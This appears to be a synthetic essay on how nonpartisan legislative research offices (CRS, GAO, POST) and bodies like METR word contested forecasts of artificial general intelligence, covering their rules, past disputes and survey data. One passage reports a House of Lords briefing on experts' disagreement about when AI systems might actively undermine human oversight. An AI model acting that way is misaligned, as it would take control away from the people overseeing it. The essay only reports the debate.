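# How nonpartisan legislative analysts present contested forecasts of artificial general intelligence

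## The three offices and the rules they write under

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Gajjar (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, an explainer for members of the UK Parliament, called AGI "theoretical" and defined it as performing at human level or better "across most cognitive tasks". The explainer's glossary defines superintelligence separately, as a system that surpasses people in most domains. Someone who would count an AI that does most desk work as AGI will expect it sooner than someone who also wants it to run a laboratory unaided. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within a few years, while others in the field expect it in decades or never.

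Legislators have practical reasons to ask when AGI might arrive. A bill can take years to pass, and a new regulator or retraining scheme needs more years to have an effect. A member who expects AGI within five years has grounds to vote now for measures that a member who expects it in fifty would call premature. Few members can judge the forecasts for themselves, and many of the people who offer to explain them have a financial interest or a cause to promote.

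Legislatures therefore employ research staff who must serve every party. The US Congress has the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), among others. The UK Parliament has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). All three tend to report that experts disagree about AGI, name who holds which view, and give no date. Written rules account for some of that wording and habit accounts for the rest, though the evidence for the habit's causes is mostly indirect.

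### The Congressional Research Service

CRS is a department of the Library of Congress that works only for Congress and takes questions from members and committees of both parties. In fiscal 2016 it handled more than 62,000 requests for custom analysis and research, a figure that Kevin Kosar, a former CRS manager, quoted in the R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service*. Under the U.S. Code, the Librarian of Congress appoints the director after consulting a joint congressional committee, and must grant the Service "complete research independence".

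Section 166 of title 2 sets out CRS's central duty. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, CRS must, "without partisan bias", advise and assist committees in the "analysis, appraisal, and evaluation" of legislative proposals. One listed purpose of that help is to estimate the probable results of a proposal and its alternatives, so Congress asked for judgement about the future as well as facts.

CRS makes no policy recommendations. This ban is a long-standing CRS policy and does not appear in section 166. Louis Fisher, a separation-of-powers specialist who worked at CRS from 1970 to 2006, recounted an early argument about it in testimony to a House committee, *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service* (2019). In 1945 Ernest Griffith, who ran the predecessor of CRS, told Congress that his new senior experts would prepare studies "without bias and without recommendations". Luther Evans,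 the Library's second-ranking official, objected that an expert sometimes has to give an opinion, as a physician does in making a diagnosis. Griffith then agreed that the experts could state an opinion and give the reasons for it.

The exchange distinguishes recommending an AI law to Congress from telling Congress that AGI is unlikely before a certain year, and why, which is closer to the physician's diagnosis. A cautious office can easily confuse the two.

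Fisher's career shows how that permission could shrink. In 2003 he published a peer-reviewed article on the decision to go to war in Iraq, in which he examined six Bush administration claims about Iraqi weapons and found that none had substance. David Broder of the *Washington Post* drew on it for a column that accused Congress of a cop-out, and Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman of the House International Relations Committee, wrote to the paper to defend the war resolution. CRS managers called Fisher in. One of the director's legal advisers told him that he had violated the Service's policy of "neutrality", a word Fisher said he had never heard applied to CRS policy in his 33 years there.

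On 23 January 2004 the director, Daniel Mulhollan, admonished Fisher in a memo. He wrote that "damage has been done" because Fisher had criticised both branches on a subject he covered for the Service. According to Fisher, management then directed all analysts to be neutral in their CRS work and in their outside writing.

Several likely allies of management did not take its side. Hyde's staff told Fisher that they objected to the column, and that Hyde welcomed "competitive analysis". Lawyers in the Library's general counsel's office concluded that Fisher had a right to publish his professional views. The CRS staff association's *Outside Writing, Lecturing Activities by CRS Staff* (2004) complained that the director's statement on outside activities was "chilling and intimidating" staff. The dispute was public by February 2006. The Federation of American Scientists' *More Turmoil at the Congressional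 Research Service* (2006) reported that a leading scholar of the presidency had written to the Librarian of Congress to support Fisher, and Senator Robert Byrd defended him in a public statement. On 6 March the Library moved Fisher to its Law Library, where, he said, his new superior wanted him to keep taking positions.

Top officials denied muzzling anyone and said they were trying to protect the agency's reputation for nonpartisanship and objectivity, according to a press account in the History News Network's *Louis Fisher*.

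Fisher was involved in the dispute and most of the detail comes from him, but Congressional Research Service policies on public comment support his account of the general climate. An internal policy on outside writing, which became an exhibit in a later lawsuit, warned that almost everything staff say or write could be controversial and that it was "important to err on the side of caution". Secrecy News' *CRS Director Moves to Restrict Analysts’ Media Contacts* (2007) described a revised media policy that required staff to report every on-the-record press contact to a supervisor within 24 hours. In 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*, a lawyer for the Library wrote that staff must avoid conduct that would undermine "the appearance of objectivity and non-partisanship". This is a stricter test than objectivity,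 since an analyst can be right about the evidence and still look partial to whoever loses the argument.

Fisher took "without partisan bias" to mean that an analyst follows the evidence and, where one side of a question is stronger, has "a duty to say so". Management, he said, took it to mean that the analyst sets out both sides and goes no further. Fisher's reading had precedent. In 1992 GAO estimated that a presidential power to strike single items from spending bills would have saved up to $70 billion over six years. Senator Byrd asked Fisher to check the figure. Working from the same data, Fisher put the savings at $2 billion to $3 billion at most, and the head of GAO then conceded that they might have been "close to zero". Nobody at CRS objected to Fisher replacing another office's estimate with his own.

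"Neutral" never became an official watchword either. The Congressional Research Service's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2006*, which covers the year of Fisher's transfer, carries the motto: timely, authoritative, nonpartisan, confidential and objective. The policies on caution deal with journalists, op-eds and scholarly articles, but not with how an analyst should phrase a forecast in a report to Congress.

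### The Government Accountability Office

GAO audits the federal government for Congress. The President appoints its head, the Comptroller General, with the Senate's consent, for a single 15-year term, so no one president or congressional majority can easily remove an unwelcome auditor. Under 31 U.S.C. § 717, the Comptroller General evaluates the results of government programmes when either house orders it, when a committee with jurisdiction asks, or on the Comptroller General's own initiative.

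GAO's audit reports commonly end with a numbered list of recommendations to an agency, and GAO tracks whether the agency follows them. A ban on recommendations therefore cannot explain how GAO writes about AGI, though it may help explain how CRS does.

GAO's auditors work under *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, which GAO itself publishes. They must obtain "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their findings and judge how objective, credible and reliable any testimony is. A typical audit compares what an agency did with what a law or plan required. Auditors cannot check a forecast of AGI this way because the event lies in the future, but they can verify that a chief executive made the prediction, on what date, and on what stated grounds.

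GAO mostly covers emerging technology for Congress in a different kind of report, the technology assessment. It set up a dedicated science and technology team in January 2019, and in *Technology & Science* it promises Congress "thorough and balanced analysis" of developments in the field. The team's early plan, summarised in the Benton Institute's *GAO Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Team*, called for standards suited to such assessments and "separate from those covering our audit work", continued work with outside experts, and a new element, the policy option.

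The GAO handbook on designing technology assessments defines policy options as "a range of possible actions a policymaker could consider" to increase a technology's benefits or reduce its problems. Staff set the policy objective where one applies, gather evidence, identify options and the dimensions on which to compare them, analyse the options and present the results. These steps do not include estimating when a technology will arrive, but they do not rule it out. GAO does not rank the options or treat them as recommendations, although its audits do recommend actions to agencies.

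### The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology

A group of parliamentarians created POST in 1989, and it serves both houses. It has 13 permanent staff and can produce roughly 30 major briefings a year, according to its current head (Bennett 2026, *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*). POST and the House of Commons Library are both part of the Commons' research and information team.

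A board advises POST. According to *About our board*, its MPs and peers roughly mirror the balance of parties, the national academies nominate its outside scientists and scholars, and members meet every quarter to discuss which topics POST should cover. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the Head of POST, not the board, decide what goes into a briefing. The office's clearest commitment to plural opinion is the policy's statement that briefings often include "a variety of views and sources", which "do not reflect the views of the authors or POST".

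POST's standard product is the POSTnote, which takes 13 weeks to produce. In Bennett's account, POST first publishes a call for contributors. A PhD student on a three-month fellowship usually does much of the research and drafting, supervised by a permanent member of staff. The student reviews the literature in the first three weeks and interviews no more than 15 people, drawn from universities, companies, public interest groups, government and Parliament. The student and supervisor finish a draft by week eight, and two parliamentary colleagues then check it for impartiality and accessibility.

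POST sends the draft out for review by week ten, and reviewers have ten working days to respond. They include the POST board, the relevant government department or regulator, and any contributor the briefing mentions by name or institution. POST asks them to comment only on impartiality, accuracy and focus. The Head of POST and a professional editor read the final version. A company that contributed to an AI briefing and is named in it therefore sees what the draft says about it before Parliament does.

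POST caps the main text of a POSTnote at 3,600 words, of which about 2,100 go to the key issues, so a briefing with seven issues has about 300 words for each. Earlier POSTnotes ran to four pages, and in UK Parliament's *Parliament for Researchers* (2020), a training session for academics, the POST adviser Cristiana Vagnoni called the page limit the hardest part of the job. POST also publishes POSTbriefs, which Parliament's trainers described as more reactive, and Rapid Responses, which staff produce much faster.

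According to Bennett, POST's techniques for impartiality include describing a range of relevant perspectives and "not providing conclusions or recommendations from POST". Bennett's source for these techniques is the House of Commons Library's *Parliamentary Research Handbook* (2017), which Bennett edited and to which a POST author contributed. The handbook is more permissive about taking positions. It says researchers can generally draw strong conclusions about several kinds of question, including "the likelihood of an event", if good evidence supports them.

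### From rules to habits

**Reporting a range of views** has the firmest written basis, at least in London. The UK Parliament slides for the 2020 training session list "Cover the entire range of perspectives" as a principle of impartiality. Mutebi's (2025) training slides for researchers, *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST)*, replace this with the softer "Show balance". Both sets of slides offer authors the same model sentence, in which most studies show one thing and some research indicates another, so that readers can tell the majority view from the minority view.

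The handbook warns more bluntly against "false balance", which means giving views far from the mainstream equal weight in order to appear balanced. On climate change, for example, a briefing should acknowledge some politicians' rejection of the science "without giving it undue prominence". The written rules therefore require analysts to include several views, but they do not require analysts to leave those views unweighed.

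The unweighed list probably comes from another part of the same handbook, a chart that plots evidence against controversy. Researchers can conclude firmly when the evidence is good and controversy is low. When a subject is controversial and the evidence is poor, they might choose "simply to present the evidence and arguments" and leave the conclusion to the parliamentarian. The date of AGI is such a subject, because there is no record of similar events to count, the definition changes, and well-known researchers contradict one another in public. An author who follows the advice ends up with a list of who thinks what. But the advice is optional, and the handbook's warning about false balance, a few pages earlier, still applies.

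In Washington, the rules have a less direct effect on how analysts treat competing forecasts. CRS must work "without partisan bias", which bars it from favouring a party. The arrival date of a technology is not inherently a party matter, so the rule covers it only if managers stretch the phrase to include every live dispute, as Fisher says they did in 2004. GAO's promise of balance and its practice of listing options without ranking them also encourage analysts to leave competing forecasts unweighed, but no rule requires a technology assessment to do so.

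Attribution is also a written requirement. "Attribute and reference" appears in both sets of POST slides, and Bennett's table of contents for a POSTnote states that authors must reference all information. The reasoning is roughly that the handbook has researchers separate fact from opinion, and a forecast of AGI is an opinion, however expert, so the author has to say whose it is. The handbook recommends direct quotation in sensitive cases, partly because it stops readers from associating a statement with the researcher who reports it. GAO's evidence standards lead to much the same wording, because an auditor can document only that someone made the forecast. For a CRS analyst working under the caution of the 2000s, attribution was the safest way to present any contested claim.

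The handbook asks for more than a name, though. It recommends giving some background on the outside experts and organisations in a briefing, so that members understand those sources' political positions. It urges "particular care" with information from anyone who may have a vested interest, and advises researchers to be open about a source that appears one-sided. A briefing that fully followed this advice would report that a chief executive expects AGI soon and add that the company uses that expectation to raise money. The phrase "some industry leaders believe" meets the rule on attribution but not the advice on vested interests. Length is probably one reason for the omission, because a clause about every speaker's motive would take up much of a 300-word allowance. Review may be another, because contributors are much more likely to object to a remark about their finances than to an accurate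 report of their views.

Avoiding dates is the habit with the least support in written guidance. No published rule of CRS, GAO or POST forbids an author to give a date or attach a probability to it, and much of the guidance supports doing so. Mutebi tells authors that a good briefing answers the question "When are the major impacts and policy decisions likely to happen?" Bennett's list of suggested content for a POSTnote includes "timescales for deployment". In section 166, Congress asked CRS for probable results.

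POST's example of how to present an uncertain prediction, which trainers used in 2020 and again in 2025, includes a year. It is a sentence about sea levels rising 0.26 to 0.77 metres by 2100. Vagnoni advised printing the range and then giving the reason for it, in this case the difficulty of modelling clouds.

POST has also published dated forecasts about AI. The explainer in which Gajjar defined AGI gives no date for it, but cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that 7% of existing UK jobs could face a high probability of automation within 5 years, 18% within 10 and just under 30% after 20. PwC had made the estimate for a government department, so Gajjar could cite a single, officially commissioned source.

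That difference may explain why AGI gets other treatment. The sea-level range comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, so a POST author can repeat its figures without taking a side. No body of that standing has issued a range for AGI. An author who wanted one would have to choose among surveys, forecasting sites and company statements, each with its own definition, or combine them. A combined figure would look very much like a conclusion from POST, which Bennett's summary of the rules excludes. Printing several dated forecasts side by side, with who made each one and how they defined AGI, would stay within the rules but take up a good part of the space for the topic.

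POST's working conditions probably also help explain why it leaves out dates. Bennett notes that the office does not need deep technical expertise in-house, because it draws on outside experts. This lets 13 people cover any subject Parliament raises, but a student with a few weeks and at most 15 interviews is poorly placed to judge one AGI forecast against another. POST also does not normally update its briefings, so a forecast year can prove wrong while the briefing is still available. A statement that experts disagree does not go out of date in the same way. POST does not state either reason; both are inferred from how it works.

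Fear of complaint is harder to establish. The handbook's advice on bias ends with a question for researchers who have relied heavily on two or three sources: "Could you justify it if someone complained?" The stakes have been higher in Washington. Kosar wrote that all the agencies that support Congress "feel the threat of legislative retribution", and recalled that GAO's budget was cut by 25% in the 1990s. In 1995 Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technology, and its staff lost their jobs. Analysts who know that history have a reason to avoid sentences that one party could hold against them, and a specific year for AGI would be easy to quote back. Fisher's case shows that CRS managers did react to a committee chairman's criticism over war powers. But no memo or testimony shows an analyst at any of the three offices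 removing an AGI date for the same reason.

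## What their papers say about AGI, and what forecasters say

### POST's explainer

The offices publish very little about AGI. POST's December 2023 explainer has three short paragraphs on AGI in the 31 pages before its references. In those paragraphs, Gajjar wrote that experts have "varying opinions on if, how and when" AGI and superintelligence are achievable.

Gajjar then gave two examples. Microsoft had released a paper claiming that some new language models had "more general intelligence than previous models", and others disputed the claim. Some experts thought human intelligence and current AI were too different to compare, for instance because AI could not learn abstract concepts. Both examples are about the systems of 2023 and neither includes a prediction, so the reader learns that opinions on timing vary but is not given any. Gajjar names only Microsoft here, and does not mention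 that it was the main investor in OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model the paper was about.

The phrase "if, how and when" also groups people with very different views. A researcher who thinks AGI is impossible and one who expects it in 2060 both count as having a "varying opinion", but the first would tell a legislator there is no reason ever to prepare, while the second might suggest starting slowly.

The passage comes directly after a summary of public opinion, in a chapter on perceptions of AI. Gajjar reported who ran the public surveys and when, and gave the sample for one of them as 4,000 adults in Britain. Gajjar gave no sample or percentages for the experts' views, although researchers had surveyed experts by then.

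Elsewhere the explainer gives dates for many of its predictions. Besides the PwC figures on jobs, Gajjar cited a PwC estimate that some uses of AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4% by 2030, and a prediction by the Government Office for Science that a few more companies could start building the most advanced models within 18 months. Gajjar also wrote that some reports suggest computing power may not keep growing at its current rate past 2030, because of cost, scarce chips and technical difficulty, and that this could hold back further advances. Such a slowdown bears directly on when AGI might arrive, or why it might not, but Gajjar discussed it ten pages before the AGI passage and did not connect the two.

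### CRS and GAO

In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short guide to six emerging military technologies, the analyst Kelley Sayler divided AI into narrow AI, general AI and artificial superintelligence, and wrote that the last two "do not yet—and may never—exist".

In this sentence, Sayler does not attribute the claim that AGI may never come to anyone, so CRS itself is making it. The primer does not add that AGI may come soon, which several company leaders were predicting by November 2024. The sentence is true but one-sided, and a member of Congress who read only this would think the doubtful view was settled.

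A second difficulty is that the chatbots of 2024 were arguably already general AI by Sayler's definition. Sayler described narrow AI as able to perform only the specific task it was trained for, and general AI as able to perform a broad range of tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. People were using the same model to translate, write computer code and summarise contracts. The claim that general AI systems "do not yet exist" is safe for 2024 only under a more demanding definition, such as POST's human-level performance across most cognitive tasks. A legislator comparing the two documents could think they agree about AGI when they define it differently.

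The primer treats other technologies more fully than AGI. Sayler gave a specific year, writing that China might field a hypersonic cruise missile in 2025. The primer also gives reasons on both sides of whether hypersonic weapons threaten strategic stability. Some analysts point to short warning times and unpredictable flight paths, while others reply that Russia and China can already reach the United States with intercontinental missiles. The primer's sentence on AGI gives no reasons for readers to weigh.

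Sayler's primer quotes a 2018 GAO report on long-range threats, in which the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assessed that quantum computing may let adversaries decrypt sensitive information. In the quoted passage, GAO named the agencies that held this view but gave no date or probability, which fits an auditor's habit of documenting who judged what. Naming the agencies tells the reader more than "some experts" would, because a member of Congress can call them and ask.

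The next edition, dated 6 January 2026, keeps Sayler's distinction between narrow AI and AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on the narrow AI that armed forces already use, according to a trade-press account, Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars Will Be Won* (2026).

Most of the Congressional Research Service's (CRS's) public work on AI does not discuss AGI. *Artificial Intelligence: CRS Products*, updated on 20 November 2026, lists more than 70 reports, legal notes and videos under 12 headings, on topics including robocalls, campaign finance, data centres' use of water and chatbots as companions. No title contains "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". The list is a selection, and a document can discuss AGI without naming it in the title, as the primer does. CRS also answers individual members privately, so some may well have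 received an unpublished memo on AGI.

Three of the listed documents cover related subjects but not AGI. Harris, Wells and Madrid (2025) wrote *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Taxonomy*, a one-page guide to AI terms, because Congress often asks which ones to define in legislation. The guide includes expert systems, robotics and "general-purpose AI models", but not AGI or superintelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the June 2026 executive order on government testing of the most capable models. It notes that the order does not define the models it covers, and it lists a deadline for nearly every agency task. It does not discuss how capable such models might become, or when.

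The third is the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about the Chinese company whose cheap models had surprised American investors. It does not say what the race is towards, but it presents a company's claim along with a comparison and a reason to discount it, which no CRS passage on AGI does. DeepSeek had reported training one model for less than $5.6 million. CRS compared that with an estimate of about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, then reported some analysts' objection that DeepSeek's figure covered only the rental of chips and left out the cost of buying them, which would be tens of millions more. CRS did not itself say that DeepSeek had misled anyone.

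In an August 2023 overview, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) addressed the speed of AI progress by quoting Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of measurements, which found that improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal". CRS also repeated the index's assessment that AI was starting to accelerate science. Because the overview names its source and dates the measurements, a member of Congress who opens it now can see that it describes 2022 and look for a newer edition.

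### The CRS brief on AI investment

The fullest recent Congressional Research Service passage on what AI might become is in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, dated 28 August 2026, which does not use the term AGI. Its author, the financial economist Eva Su, wrote that observers generally agree that AI investment is paying for a "potential transformation in the economy and society", although the nature, size and timing of that transformation remain uncertain. She reported that some "industry observers" foresee a post-scarcity economy in which AI makes goods abundant, while critics argue that "such expectations may be overstated."

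The passage names no one. But the brief's web links roughly follow the order of its sentences, and one at this point leads to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. The brief is about whether the government should own part of such companies, and it describes a Senate bill that would make certain AI firms hand over a 50% stake. So one of the "industry observers" runs the kind of company the government might partly own, and a member reading a printed copy would have no way to know that. Su did name Anthropic and OpenAI a page later, as companies that had published proposals for sharing the wealth from AI.

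Su was more precise about other forecasts. The brief reports that one investment manager expects cumulative extra spending on AI infrastructure of about $7.5 trillion from 2026 through 2030, and that another firm's baseline is about $7.6 trillion through 2031. It compares these with earlier investment booms, from American canals in the 1830s to the internet companies of the late 1990s, and notes that excessive investment has often ended in a market correction. Readers can use that record to judge today's investors' optimism, but the brief offers no such record for predictions about the technology itself, even though the spending makes sense only if the technology succeeds.

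Su wrote that as of July 2026 AI "had not reached its projected long-term capacity", and that there was no evidence of widespread disruption to the labour market. The second claim is a dated finding, but the first refers to a projection without giving its source or the year it was for.

### The House of Lords Library

The House of Lords Library wrote a briefing for a short debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI controllable. The Library wrote that experts disagree "as to when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk". The wording resembles POST's, but it is about AI systems that actively undermine human oversight, not about when AGI will arrive. Someone could expect AGI soon and think it controllable, or worry about losing control of a system well short of AGI.

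The Library explained this disagreement much better than POST explained its own, because a peer who read it would know what sort of news ought to change their mind. It began by saying that experts agree AI systems could not undermine human control at the time. It cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a review commissioned by 30 countries, which found that some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so, and a December 2025 report from the government's AI Security Institute, which found that some of those abilities were improving. It then said that experts disagree about how fast the abilities will advance and whether AI systems would use them.

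The briefing treats superintelligence less carefully. It defines superintelligence as AI that could outcompete people in "all cognitive tasks" (POST and CRS both say "most") and mentions a debate on whether it could threaten human existence, without naming anyone. A footnote gives one source for each side. One is an October 2025 *Time* article by Andrea Miotti calling for a movement to prohibit superintelligent AI. The other is a July 2023 *Economist* article by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, with a headline saying fears of existential risk are overdone.

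Both authors had something at stake. Miotti leads ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban. The briefing reports this in a later section but doesn't link it to the footnote. Agüera y Arcas was then a vice-president at Google. The articles are also more than two years apart, a long time in a field where systems change every few months. Readers who skip the footnotes will not know that the debate in the text is between a campaigner writing in 2025 and a company researcher writing in 2023.

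The table records what each passage gives its reader about the future of AI.

| Passage | Who holds the views | Date or probability | Count of experts | Speakers' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajjar, on AGI | Microsoft; otherwise "experts" | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Congressional Research Service, defence primer | Nobody; CRS speaks for itself | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Congressional Research Service, investment brief | "Industry observers" and "critics"; Amodei only through a link | None for the technology; spending forecasts to 2030 and 2031 | "Observers generally agree" that a transformation is possible | Only the word "industry" |
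| House of Lords Library, on superintelligence | Two authors, in a footnote | None | None | Not mentioned |

### What forecasters have said

AGI forecasters have been much more specific, and a few of their numbers show how wide a range of views the phrase "varying opinions" covers.

Executives forecast short timelines, mostly with hedges. In the essay that CRS linked to, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could be one or two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. By powerful AI he means, roughly, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that can work alone for days or weeks. He also repeated a warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Su's brief treats large-scale job losses as a scenario discussed in theoretical terms, so this dated forecast, from a source it already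 linked to, would have been relevant. Elon Musk predicted full AGI by 2029 when he presented xAI in 2023. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a probability of about 50% by 2030 in a July 2025 interview.

These three forecasts do not strictly conflict, because saying that something "could" happen in two years is consistent with a 50% chance by 2030. Only Hassabis says how confident he is, and his forecast leaves an even chance that AGI comes later or not at all. All three men run companies that raise money on the promise of the technology. That is a reason to want a second opinion, although they may still be right, and they see unreleased systems that outsiders do not.

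Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known doubters. He argues that language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become, and that a different technology must replace them. He also has a stake in the debate, since he left Meta to start a company that is building an alternative. A briefing that mentioned the optimists' stake but not his would mislead readers in the doubters' favor.

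The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 presidential panel report. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is evidence against the idea that AGI needs only bigger versions of present systems. But the question was about method, not timing, so a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still have expected AGI within ten years by another route.

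The best-known source for dates is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 and published in January 2024. They asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was instead about the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Logically, the two events should arrive close together, but the change in the question moved the date by 69 years, a larger gap than the one between Amodei and most sceptics.

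The same survey shows how quickly such forecasts go out of date. In one year, its 50% date for machines doing every task moved from about 2060 to 2047. The researchers in the 2023 round answered before any of the systems of 2025 and 2026 existed, so for a legislator in late 2026, the 2047 date is a record of what the field thought then. Progress since has kept short forecasts in circulation. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, linked them to that progress and described AGI forecasts for "the near to medium term".

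An analyst therefore could not have settled the date by looking up a survey. But Gajjar could have told members of Parliament more than "if, how and when" by citing a 2022 survey that was already available. Researchers as a group thought AGI more likely than not to arrive eventually, typically put it decades away, and gave a small but real chance of its arriving within about ten years. That chance would have given even a member with no view on the date a reason to ask what happens if AGI comes early.

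### The same wording without the mandate

The duty to serve every party may not explain this wording, because a group without that duty writes similarly. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and no law requires it to be neutral between political parties. METR's *AGI*, a short undated brief whose latest sources are from May 2025, says that "debate remains about how or when AGI will be achieved". It adds that some believe a few more years of scaling (training with more computing power and data) will be enough, while others believe fundamentally new approaches are necessary.

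This is close to how the offices write. The brief gives no names or numbers for the two camps and no view on which is right. Musk's 2029 forecast appears only in a footnote, in the title of an article cited to support the statement that several companies intend to build AGI. The source for the two camps is the 2025 panel report with the 76% figure, so METR had a lopsided count of experts on this very question but wrote "some" and "others".

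They also left out their own evidence, a March 2025 METR study which found that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. The study projected that, if the trend continued, within a decade AI agents would handle many software tasks that take people days or weeks. The brief uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. The projection falls short of that definition, since software is only one kind of work and the trend could break. Still, few organisations were better placed to comment on timing.

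METR's wording differs from the offices' in one respect. It has "how or when" without POST's "if", and so assumes that AGI will be achieved. Sayler's "may never" leaves that open but doesn't mention that AGI could come soon. Each author avoided making a forecast but still conveyed an attitude to one by choosing which possibility to mention.

CNAS also declined to judge "whether or when" AGI will emerge, though its report is entirely about AGI. It could leave the date open because its subject is how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. METR and the offices do not state a reason of this kind.

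CRS prints spending forecasts to 2031 and a year for a Chinese missile despite its statutory duty to be nonpartisan, and POST prints percentages of jobs at risk despite its rules on impartiality. METR has no such mandate, yet its wording about AGI is also vague, so the mandate is unlikely to be the only cause. All three organizations write in a short format, face a contested definition of AGI, and have no official body whose number they could repeat. METR may also have its own reasons for caution, since it tests companies' models and often needs their cooperation.

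Two outside bodies are a small sample, and both write for policymakers, so they may have picked up the style from documents like those CRS and POST produce. The mandate could also affect which topics an office chooses to write about. METR published a brief devoted to AGI, and CNAS a full report. None of the AI products that CRS listed in November 2026 has AGI in its title, although Congress had debated bills on frontier AI over the preceding year.

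## The case for reporting views without weighing or dating them

An office that serves every party is useful to a legislator largely because the legislator's opponents accept its work too. A member who wants to pause AI development and a member who wants to subsidise it can both cite a paper that reports experts' disagreement about AGI without weighing their views or choosing a date. If the paper gave 2035 as the likely date for AGI, at least one of them would have a reason to attack it, and might then distrust the office's next paper on pensions or fighter jets.

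The offices also have little basis for predicting a date. They have no forecasting staff, and people define AGI so differently that critics could dispute whether a forecast was right even after its date had passed. Members can get dates from many other people, so an office would gain little by publishing even a correct one. An error would stay in print under the office's name, and opponents could quote it whenever the office published something they disliked.

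### Brokers and advocates

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes issue advocates from honest brokers, terms from his book *The Honest Broker* that are useful for this argument. An issue advocate tries to reduce a decision-maker's choices, often to one, while an honest broker clarifies or adds to them. Pielke compares the broker to a travel website such as Expedia, which shows customers their options and leaves them to decide.

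Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who passes off a political preference as a scientific finding. He also worries that authoritative advisory bodies sometimes drift into advocacy and lose their legitimacy.

Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point about Congress in 2006, in a passage reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. He wrote that members often want a trustworthy account of their options, with the pros and cons of each, and do not want anyone to tell them what to do.

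Pielke and Peha were writing about policy choices. A date for AGI is a prediction, but it can narrow a legislator's choices without mentioning any of them. If CRS wrote that AGI was thirty years away, a bill giving the government emergency powers over AI companies would look foolish, and if it wrote three years, so would a bill with a five-year phase-in. An analyst with no preference between the bills would still have influenced the choice. The effect on a legislator could be much the same as that of Pielke's stealth advocate, who hides a preference on purpose.

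However, Pielke's framework also includes a "science arbiter", who answers questions that science can settle, as an expert committee does when it reviews a vaccine. When AGI will arrive sounds like that kind of question, but defenders of the offices can reply that science cannot settle it yet. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, summarises Pielke as leaving experts two roles, advocate and honest broker, when uncertainty is high and values are in dispute, as is the case with AGI.

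Pielke adds that committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals do, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. This is a strong argument against asking a PhD student on a three-month POST fellowship to choose a date, but a much weaker one against asking a well-chosen panel.

### What happened to the Office of Technology Assessment

Those who warn against taking sides can cite the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972. It produced about 750 reports and papers for Congress. Although the two parties had equal numbers on its governing board and its reports set out options without recommending any, Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

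OTA faced accusations of bias early on. In 1980 the reporter Donald Lambro wrote that its studies always agreed with the views of Senator Ted Kennedy. The fiercest dispute was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, accused part of OTA of caring more about discrediting the plan than about balanced analysis. OTA's director had three analysts review the disputed study. The reviewers praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a former congressman, defended the work in 2016, saying that OTA could see the technology would not work as claimed and had reported this.

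This is the closest precedent for an office judging an AGI forecast. OTA had assessed whether a future technology would do what its promoters promised, and its conclusion suited one party. OTA made no recommendations, but that did not protect it, which supports the view that an office should be wary of giving technical verdicts as well as policy advice.

But the timing of the closure does not fit the story well. OTA's budget kept growing after the missile dispute and peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. According to the CRS history, the central complaint in the debate over closing OTA was that it duplicated the work of others. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded it, said that CRS and GAO could do the same job, and conceded that OTA "has done a good job". A fact sheet by the Foundation for American Innovation attributes the closure to a political pledge to cut legislative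 branch staff.

Some Republicans tried to save OTA. Representative Amo Houghton, who favoured smaller government, told The New York Times (*Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, 1995) that OTA was an impartial "honest broker" and that his colleagues were cutting indiscriminately. He proposed moving most of its money and analysts to CRS. Henry Hyde, who was later involved in Fisher's dispute with CRS, spoke in favour of the proposal, but it did not become law.

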